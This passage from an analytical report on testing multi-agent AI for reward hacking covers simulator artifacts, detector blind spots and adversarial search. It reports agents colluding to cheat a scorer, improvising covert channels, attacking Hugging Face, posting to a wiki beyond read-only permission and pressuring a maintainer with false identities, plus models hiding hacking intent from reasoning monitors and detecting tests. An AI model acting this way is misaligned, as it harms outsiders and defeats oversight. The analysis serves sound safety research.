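In another case, by contrast, only tests of larger groups would have revealed a reversal in preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

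The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer therefore cannot pick one size that is large enough for every model and task. Flint and colleagues warn that current testing may miss risks that appear only at particular sizes, and Baronchelli, a co-author, told Quadir that testers need to try a range of sizes.

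In the mathematical analysis of very large groups, agreement on either word is stable for some combinations of model and word pair, yet every group that starts with empty memories ends up with the same word. A group that begins close enough to agreement on the other word will stay with it. If that other option were a hack, a developer who always started tests with empty memories could run any number of them without seeing the group adopt it.

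Flint and colleagues say that the bias they measure is a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what the group chooses, and that it does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. The bias is therefore a collective failure related to reward hacking, but not an instance of it. Their experiments also used only groups of copies of one model, in which any agent could meet any other.

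*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports how likely agents were to adopt an opinion, given how many in the group already held it. Across three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. Larger groups were therefore likely to be at least as susceptible as groups of 50 to settling on an opinion their members would not choose alone. Again, the agents were not exploiting a reward.

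### Is an equilibrium that tests miss too rare to matter?

If a hacking equilibrium doesn't appear in 1,000 tests, that is reasonable evidence that it will rarely appear in use, provided every deployed group starts in the same way as the tested groups and works no longer than they did. But at a rate of one group in 1,160, about 860 of a million deployed groups would still tip into the equilibrium. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each group does.

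The argument fails when deployed groups run for longer than the tested ones. Suppose the developer tests 100 groups of ten agents for ten rounds each, and each agent deviates with probability 2% in every round. That is 1,000 rounds in total, so the chance that no group tips is again 42%. The developer then deploys the same groups for 1,000 rounds each without a reset. By the end, 58% of them will have tipped. Groups that tip stay tipped, so about a third of all the work will come from groups in the hacking equilibrium.

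The zero-failure bound is still correct here. After 1,000 rounds in which no group tipped, it puts the chance of tipping at no more than about 0.3% per round, and the true figure is 0.09%. But the bound only covers how often groups enter the hacking equilibrium, and the amount of hacked work also depends on how long they stay there.

Deployed groups may also start from states that the tests did not. Suppose a faulty software update makes the checker reject honest programs for an afternoon, and all ten agents start hacking to get anything accepted. The company repairs the checker that evening, but the next morning each agent still earns 4 by hacking and 0 by honest work, so the hacking continues. Cahyono's colluding pairs similarly kept colluding after the reward for it had stopped.

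A group in which every agent hacks on every job is much easier to notice than one with an occasional hack, so the company could find it soon after it tips with a few spot checks of deployed work, provided the checks can detect the hack. If the company also restarted every group after ten rounds, as in the test, the share of work from tipped groups would fall from about a third to about 0.5%.

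## What do the simulator and the hack detector get wrong?

Spot checks and tests count only the hacks that a detector recognises. Tests also depend on a simulator, and the calculations so far have assumed that it behaves exactly like the real system.

A simulator artifact is behaviour that appears, or fails to appear, because the simulator differs from the system it simulates. Suppose the company tests its coding team in a sandbox with a simplified checker. If only the simplified checker accepts programs that exit early, the agents may use a hack in the test that would fail in real work. If only the real checker has this flaw, the test won't show the hack, and the agents may start using it once they start real work.

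A hack found in simulation is therefore only known to work in the simulator. To confirm it, the company has to reproduce it in the real system, which for code can be as simple as submitting the same program to the real checker. A hack that fails there can still be informative, because agents that broke an explicit rule to use it may break the rule again when they find a real flaw.

### Exploits of simulated physics

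In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a well-known early example from OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards. The hiders had a head start, and agents on both teams could move objects and lock them in place.

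After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.

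This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. A real robot could not move a box this way while standing on it, so the exploit is not evidence of what robots would do. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the play area behind a shield of boxes and agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

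Other surprising strategies did not depend on faulty physics. In one variant, the seekers earned points by collecting food, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the head start, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in. Real robots playing by the same rules might be able to do this too. A tester therefore has to work out what an exploit depends on before dismissing it as a simulator artifact.

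Box surfing took more than three times as long to appear as the defence against ramps. A tester who stopped at 300 million games would have seen no sign of it. (The agents were learning throughout, so this is the time it took to discover the exploit, and a trained agent could use it at once.)

The experiment also shows how a simulator can hide an exploit. When the researchers removed the walls, the agents got through at most four of the six stages, so box surfing never appeared. With no walls and only one agent on each side, they got through two. Walls have no obvious connection to riding on boxes, so a developer building a simpler test environment might well have left them out.

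### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the simulator is slightly wrong at every step. The usual measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any set of next states. Let ε be the maximum error per step and H the number of steps in a run.

If a simulated run and a real run have matched so far, it is possible to pair them so that they also match at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then match for the whole run with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. A hack can occur in one run and not the other only if the two diverge, so

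|P_real(hack) − P_sim(hack)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

This assumes the agents follow the same policies in both settings. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the difference can be as large as 9.5%. Suppose that at each step the real checker has a 0.1% chance of crashing and then accepting everything for the rest of the run, while the simulated checker never crashes. If the agents hack whenever the checker crashes and never otherwise, they will hack in none of the simulated runs and in up to 9.5% of the real ones.

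Running more tests does not reduce this error. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate in the simulator is 0.1%, so the bound on the real rate is 9.6%. After three million clean runs, the bound on the real rate is still 9.5%. The company could claim a real rate of at most 0.1% if it had 6,000 clean runs and an error per step of at most 0.000005. The limited number of runs and the error would then each contribute about 0.05%.

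The bound Hε is the worst case. The real gap may be much smaller, because many errors, such as a small difference in a program's running time, have nothing to do with hacking. But a tester who does not know which errors matter cannot assume the gap is smaller.

Checking a simulator's accuracy is harder when several agents act at once. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 trials, a tester must observe the same situation about 3,000 times. If one agent has 10 possible actions, the tester needs 30,000 observations for each state of the system. Five agents with 10 actions each have 100,000 (10⁵) possible combinations of actions, so the tester needs 300 million observations for each state. At one observation per second, this would take about nine and a half years.

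Developers can often avoid most of this work. A software sandbox can run the real checker and tools, which removes the error from those parts. If two agents work on separate files and cannot affect each other, the tester can also check their actions separately. The remaining errors come from what the developer has to imitate, such as customers, human reviewers and outside services, and from the timing of simultaneous actions. Separate checks would miss a fault that occurs only when two agents write to the shared record at the same moment, and a multi-agent hack might depend on such a fault.

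### Why a simulator can rank two teams in the wrong order

Developers also use simulations to compare versions of a team. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when such comparisons can go wrong. A world model is a set of predictions about what happens after each action, so a simulator contains one. Write J_sim(π) and J_real(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect in the simulator and in reality. The simulator is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

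J_sim(π) < J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) > J_real(π′).

This has the same form as the earlier definition of hackable rewards, except that the reward function stays the same and the rankings differ because actions have different consequences in the simulator than in reality. If a team scores a point for every step without a hack, one version of the team could hack less than another in an exploitable simulator but more in reality.

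The main theorem covers every set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in the simulator and in reality, or all earn the same reward in either one. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, agents that choose actions based only on the current state, and rewards that count for less the later they arrive.

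The proof is based on how expected reward responds to small changes in a policy. If some change raises expected reward in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the simulator and reality rank policies that differ by that change in opposite orders. If the set contains no such change, the same small changes improve expected reward in both, and the paper proves that both must then rank all the policies in the same order. This step uses the fact that expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. As with reward hacking, restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help.

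The results for finite sets of policies differ more. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the earlier guarantee that some unhackable proxy exists does not carry over to world models. One reason is that expected reward is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities, which must also be non-negative and sum to 1. A company using a simulator to compare two releases may well still get the right order, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

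The main theorem also leaves open how large the reversals are, so the paper derives a limit. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible total reward. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that two policies cannot be ranked in opposite orders by more than

H(H − 1)/(H − 1 + 1/ε)

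in both the simulator and reality. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this is 9 points out of a possible 100. Reducing it to 1 point would require an error per step of about 0.0001.

The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that agents see the full state of the system, whereas coding agents usually see only part of it. In a multi-agent setting, it applies most directly to a single agent whose co-players keep their policies fixed. The theorem therefore gives us reason to distrust small differences between simulated scores, but it doesn't show that simulated comparisons are usually wrong.

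### Artificial triggers

A test in an accurate simulator can still mislead if it presents agents with something they would not encounter in deployment. This matters most in tests of whether hacks spread, because testers usually plant the first hack.

In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases (57%), but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84 (13%). At those rates, the chance that none of ten independent agents would copy a cheat is about 25% if the experimenters wrote it and about 1 in 4,800 if other agents did. All 84 agents copied a cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when he presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt.

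A tester can also make the trigger stronger than anything agents would normally meet. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a set of messages and kept the versions that spread best. They then gave the resulting message to one agent in a team of six and looked for the idea in the other agents' memory files. The ideas included harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over humans.

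Whether an idea spread depended on the model. For example, Gemini 3 Flash agents took up AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents did not. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune, even to new messages the researchers evolved to overcome it. The researchers concluded that such ideas are a real but currently limited risk.

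Several of the ideas worked only in the setting where they had evolved. Ideas evolved in a team where the first agent could message everyone spread poorly when that agent could message only one other. Many ideas that did well over two transmissions lost their original content over ten. The researchers also ran the same search in a copy they built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no idea that spread successfully there.

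Anderson suggests another reading, that the ease of stopping the spread might be some evidence that realistic spread is hard to simulate, because researchers would need to sample the ideas that real groups of agents are likely to develop. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that using a language model to rewrite the messages biased the search, so it found some ways to spread an idea but not necessarily the best ones.

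The simulations alone cannot settle which reading is right, since artificial ideas would be easy to stop under either. Papadopoulos and colleagues' one piece of evidence from outside a simulator comes from the real Moltbook, where they found several attempts to spread ideas but no very successful ones. This supports their conclusion for social networks, though not necessarily for teams that earn rewards by passing a checker.

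Vaid's results are less reassuring for such teams. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record labeled it as accepted. The warning that worked against mind viruses came from the agents' standing instructions rather than from a teammate, but the standing instructions of Vaid's agents also prohibited cheating. A safeguard that stops an artificial idea may therefore fail against a hack that has visibly earned a reward.

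### What the detector misses

A detector's sensitivity is the share of hacks it flags. A detector built around known hacks may have high sensitivity for those hacks but zero for other kinds.

Hu and colleagues' counting rule, for example, covers only three known tricks. Their stricter checker uses the same test inputs as the flawed one, so a program with the expected answers written into it can pass both. In their training runs, two models passed the stricter checker mainly in this way. Treating a pass as proof of honest work would have hidden these hacks.

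Reading an agent's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect hacks. In about 30% of confirmed hacks by those two models, the reasoning left out the trick or presented it as legitimate. For the other two models that Hu and colleagues trained, the figure was nearly 100%. Using a detector in training can make the reasoning even less reliable. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor detected hacks by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward and trained the model hard against it, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

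Multi-agent hacks are also hard to detect because each agent may do only an innocent-looking part of the work. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails when an attacker divides a harmful task among them. In the earlier coder and reviewer example, the reviewer's actions alone would look like an ordinary approval.

Detectors can miss hacks by single agents too. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software tasks that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and used a language model to help examine all 1,300 runs for hacks. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to cheat, and in 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work designed to bypass the scoring. None of these submissions earned a reward.

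The researchers call these rates lower bounds because their method finds only hacks that leave traces in an agent's actions or set off an alarm in the scoring system. They did not measure how many hacks it misses. The result that no hack earned a reward has the same limitation. A hack that got past both the scoring system and the examination would look like an honest success, so readers cannot tell from the 132 failures how many such hacks there were.

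Comparisons between models can also be distorted if the detector catches a larger share of one model's hacks than another's. The detector found a submitted bypass in 26% of GPT-5.5's runs and 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. If it caught all of GPT-5.5's bypasses and the two models cheated equally often, it must have missed about 98% of Opus 4.7's. That is unlikely, so some of the difference is probably real. But if the detected rates were 10% and 5%, a detector that caught all of the first model's hacks and half of the second's would explain the gap.

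### How sensitivity changes the bound

The earlier bound of about 3/n after n clean runs assumed a perfect detector. If runs contain a hack with probability p, and the detector flags a share s of those runs, then a run raises a flag with probability ps. The 3/n bound therefore applies to ps, which makes the upper bound on p about

3/(ns).

| Detector sensitivity | 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
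|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 300,000 |

A tester can estimate the detector's sensitivity, s, to known hacks by planting some and counting how many it flags, but the estimate may not apply to new kinds of hack. Suppose the detector catches every hack of nine known kinds and none of a tenth kind that nobody has thought of. Its sensitivity would be 90% if all ten kinds were equally common, but zero if the team used only the tenth. In that case, no number of clean runs would put a bound on how often the team hacks.

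Published precision figures don't measure how many hacks a detector misses. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are hacks, so a detector that flags only the most obvious ones can have perfect precision and still miss most hacks. In Vaid's first experiment, the detector's precision was 78%, and after he revised it, its precision was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments.

Checking a sample of unflagged work is more useful for finding missed hacks. Vaid had readers examine all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the unflagged ones. If readers checked 300 of 3,000 unflagged submissions and found no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged submissions containing hacks would still be about 1%, or 30 submissions. Vaid's readers were language models, so they could also have overlooked some kinds of hack.

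The detector can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one honest run in 1,000, a team that never hacks has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a flag. Someone then has to check each flag, and a reviewer who expects false alarms may dismiss a new kind of hack as one of them.

Errors in the simulator and the detector add up. After n clean runs, the bound on the real hack rate is about

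3/(ns) + Hε.

With 3,000 runs, a sensitivity of 50%, 100 steps per run and an error per step of 0.00001, this comes to 0.2% plus 0.1%, or 0.3%. Ten times as many runs would cut the 0.2% to 0.02% but leave the 0.1% unchanged.

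## What do agents meet in deployment that the test left out?

The combined bound of 0.3% covers only the kinds of runs the company tested. Suppose 5% of the team's real jobs are of a kind the test never included, such as jobs where a customer's own agent sends the requests. The team could hack in every such job and still have passed the test.

### The bound for untested cases

Let b be the upper bound on the hack rate for the tested kinds of run, and δ the share of deployed runs of other kinds. The overall hack rate is then at most

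(1 − δ)b + δ ≤ b + δ.

With b = 0.3% and δ = 5%, this comes to 5.3%. More tests of the same kinds would bring b closer to zero but leave δ at 5%.

The formula uses the worst case, in which the team hacks in every untested run. If the company had good reason to think the rate in those runs was at most 20%, the bound would fall to 0.3% plus 1%, or 1.3%. A clean test gives no such reason, because it includes none of those runs. A rate near 100% is possible, since all of Vaid's Luna agents cheated once their record contained three accepted cheats.

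The company can do better if the test covered every kind of deployed job, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 2,700 of 3,000 test runs were short jobs and 300 were long ones, while real work is half short and half long. The team hacked in 27 short jobs (1%) and 30 long ones (10%), or 1.9% of all runs. To correct for the different mix, the tester weights each run by its job type's share of deployment divided by that type's share of the test. Short jobs get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and long jobs get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The reweighted hack rate is 5.5%, which is what the company should expect in deployment.

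If a test finds no hacking, the safe correction is to multiply the bound by the largest weight. Here, 3,000 clean runs would support a bound of 0.5% instead of 0.1%, because all the hacking might occur in the long jobs, which the test sampled least.

Reweighting fails for any kind of job that the test never sampled. The weight divides by that kind's share of the test, which is zero, and there is no run to apply it to. Reweighting also assumes that each kind of job has the same hack rate in the test as in deployment, but simulator errors can make the two rates differ. For a team of agents, the kind of job also depends on which co-players are present, so the number of kinds quickly becomes unmanageable.

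### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be alone

Testers can also be wrong about which conditions their test contains. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation, so it assumed that no agent would have co-players.

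Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the roughly 1,200 agents mentioned earlier found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

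The attack grew out of a joint attempt to hack the evaluation's reward. The agents had worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Most of the agents that joined at the busiest hour hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

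Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. An analyst who assumed each agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted this. But many of these agents had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

Many of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, also from August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

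This was not the first such board. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note for others that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training led some of them to improvise channels when the tool was unavailable. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. A month later, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system on 6 July, which erased the messages, but agents had set up a new board by 8 July. Some employees therefore had evidence, well before the attack, that the agents were not isolated.

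The incident is limited evidence about deployment because its conditions were unusual. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed agents would do something similar.

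OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who think these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. The central finding is less open to doubt, because it rests on the messages themselves and on about 1,300 transcripts that the investigators matched to the messages. They estimate that these transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

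### A public wiki and a live internet connection

In another case, OpenAI's agents were looking things up on the web and had permission to read pages but not to write on them. They found a way to post on a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they shared answers and ways of cheating. The researchers Clark quotes counted about 18,000 posts and date the incident to mid-June, while Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months.

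Reuters reported that outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching online for unauthorised activity by AI agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face, and Nolan writes that the company confirmed it only after the Reuters story. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Public incident reports are a poor guide to how often agents leave their tested conditions, since these reports depended partly on who was searching for incidents.

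The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

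Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, and for 17 of the actions. Those nine were 21% of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs. If each had about nine runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of its runs with such actions is 28%, even if the runs were independent. They may not have been, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had created, although AISI was assessing each agent separately.

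AISI deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

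All three incidents happened while developers or testers were training or evaluating models, so none shows how often reward hacking occurs in deployment. But they show that testers with extensive access to their own systems were wrong about who the agents could contact and what they could affect. A company that deploys agents among customers and other firms' software usually has less control over who its agents can contact and what they can affect.

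### Other differences from the test

Customers leave out information, change their minds and ask for things that cannot be done. Impossible tasks played a part in OpenAI's incident, and apparently impossible ones in AISI's. AISI now plans extra checks that the intended method can solve each of its tasks. That makes its capability scores fairer, but a test for reward hacking needs some impossible tasks, because customers will continue to set them and they are one of the conditions most likely to lead to hacking.

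Agents from other developers are harder to include in a test. The company can copy its own four coding agents into a sandbox, but not the purchasing agent that a customer connects next month. The company may not know which model that agent runs on, what instructions it has or when its owner updates it.

Different companies' agents may also share an environment, such as a popular website. Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once. Suppose an untested condition affects all thousand of the teams imagined earlier, but only on one day in 20. On average, this is the same as affecting 5% of runs every day. But in the worst case, where every affected run is hacked, the company gets 200,000 hacked runs in one day instead of 10,000 a day, and has less time to react.

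Real jobs can also last longer than tests. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after the first message on the main board. A one-day test would have recorded many attempts to cheat but not the attack.

In deployment, agents' tools change and break. OpenAI found that the models involved in the incident were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. A sandbox in which every tool works doesn't include those conditions. A test also can't include failures of a tool that the company deploying the agents added later, even if the agents' models are the same.

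Actions in deployment also have real consequences. An agent that deletes a file in a sandbox harms nobody, and an agent that can tell the difference may take risks in a sandbox that it would avoid in deployment. AISI has not determined how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If they thought the scenario was fictional, their behaviour might overstate what they would do knowingly. But an agent that mistakes a real system for a test could still do damage.

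### When models recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell evaluations from real interactions. Given one randomly chosen example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. That model is older than those in the incidents above, so the figure may be too low for current models. It also measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it.

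Suppose agents recognise a share r of their test runs and never hack in those, but behave normally in the rest. Only n(1 − r) of the n test runs are then informative, so the upper bound after a clean test is about

3/(n(1 − r)).

If the agents recognise 90% of the tests (r = 90%), 3,000 clean runs bound their rate of hacking in deployment at 1% instead of 0.1%. If they recognise every test, clean runs place no limit on that rate. The tester usually does not know r, and can estimate it roughly from the agents' reasoning only if they write down their suspicions that they are being tested. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

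Clark reports that prover-phi, an agent in the DeepMind run described earlier, suspected that the exercise was an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether agents behave as their developers intend. It demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen their problems. We can't tell whether it would have done the same without that suspicion.

Agents do not always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation knew that a scorer would grade them, and much of their cheating was an attempt to get past it. Recognition can therefore make a test's hack rate too high or too low. To find out which, a developer would have to compare the same agents in tests they recognise and tests they do not.

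### How far developers can narrow the gap

The case for simulated testing is that developers can make the test more like deployment, replay real jobs, and release a system gradually. Each of these steps reduces either the share of cases left untested or the harm those cases can do.

Replicating deployment more closely can change test results substantially. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym evaluations with the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its level under the plainer prompts OpenAI uses for research models. This is good evidence that the original settings exaggerated the risk from the released product, but it comes from OpenAI itself and covers one benchmark and one kind of misbehaviour. Even a hundredfold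 reduction may not be enough at scale. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a thousand teams completing 200 runs a day each would still produce 200 cases a day.

A more realistic test can also be more dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could work as a capable human attacker would, and that access let them target real people. AISI is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring while trying to keep its tests realistic. A sandbox that blocks all outside contact is safer, but it cannot show how agents would treat the people and systems outside it.

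Replaying deployment data means giving a new version of the team real jobs from the past, with the messages and shared records that came with them. The replay contains real users' requests in roughly their real proportions. The company can also use it to estimate δ with the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of job that appear exactly once by the total number of jobs. If 10,000 logged jobs include 200 kinds that appear only once, about 2% of future jobs will be of kinds missing from the log. The estimate assumes that the mix of jobs stays the same and that the log records whatever makes one kind different from another. OpenAI could not have discovered its mistake about isolation from a log that did not record contact between agents.

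Replay works less well for interaction, because once a new agent does something the old one did not, the log contains no record of how its co-players would have responded. If the new agent departs from the log with probability 2% at each step, only 13% of runs still match it after 100 steps. Once a run departs from the log, the company has to simulate the co-players.

Monitors are easier to test this way because they can read a recorded run without changing it. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on recordings from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results suggest that monitoring could have limited the damage. But OpenAI made its improvements after studying the incident, so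 the results are weaker evidence of how well monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

In a staged release, the company deploys to a few customers, watches for problems and then expands. The first stage tests the agents directly with real users, tools and outside agents. Suppose 10 teams of agents complete a total of 2,000 jobs a day for 30 days, and no hack is detected. If the jobs are independent and the detector misses nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of hacking in that group's jobs is 0.005%. If each team's jobs depend on each other because they share a record, it is safer to count teams instead. With no hacks in ten teams, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would hack at some point in their first 30 days is 26%.

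The next group of customers may bring new kinds of job, but the company can limit this risk by expanding in small steps. If at most 0.5% of jobs at each step are of a new kind, the bound for that step is the earlier bound plus 0.5 percentage points. This works only if the company can recognise new kinds of job, and some conditions, such as thousands of agents using the same website, may not arise until the release is large.

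Staged release also depends on noticing problems quickly. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. With the same delay, the 10 teams in the first stage would complete another 16,000 jobs before the company could respond.

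## Can adversarial search or formal proof close the gap?

A company could search for the conditions most likely to cause reward hacking instead of relying on random test runs to reveal it, or it could try to prove that no conditions cause it. This is the strongest reply to the argument so far, because a true worst case would cover every co-player and a proof would cover every run.

### Training a co-player to provoke hacks

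The company can search for dangerous co-players by freezing its coding team and training another agent to work alongside it. The new agent earns a point each time the team hacks. If training finds the best possible strategy for that agent, the team's hack rate alongside it is the highest that any agent in its position could cause.

Game theorists call such a strategy a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. The value of the game is the average payoff that perfect play guarantees. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best response earns against it.

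A learned adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, whereas an exact best response gives the true figure. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Since the value of the game is 0, the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. But a learning opponent that settled on always playing rock would win a quarter of the rounds, lose a quarter and earn 0 on average, and a tester might conclude that the player had no weakness.

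Computing an exact best response requires accounting for every situation the game can reach. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that this is feasible in some small games but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. It is also far from feasible for a team of agents writing free-form code and messages.

Reward hacking is usually not zero-sum. In the earlier example, the coder and reviewer both gain from it. But once the company has frozen the team, finding the worst co-player is a single-agent problem, and the same difference between exact and learned answers applies. If a hack needs two cooperating co-players, the company has to train both together.

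### Superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training adversaries against a frozen copy of it. Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

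The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. They repeated the attack and got a different adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" adversary won 95.7% of games against the protected version, with KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Yet both adversaries played so badly that they lost to amateurs.

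These results strongly support adversarial search as a way to find failures. KataGo was far stronger than any human, and ordinary games would have given little evidence that such a weak player could beat it.

Withstanding a known adversary is weak evidence of robustness, as later attempts to defend KataGo show. KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network released in May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. After the researchers retrained the adversary against that network, the adversary won 47% of games in which the network used search.

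Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's own training on cyclic positions had cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Further training of the adversary brought it back up to 92%.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it in 81% of games.
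- A program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, also lost to cyclic attacks.

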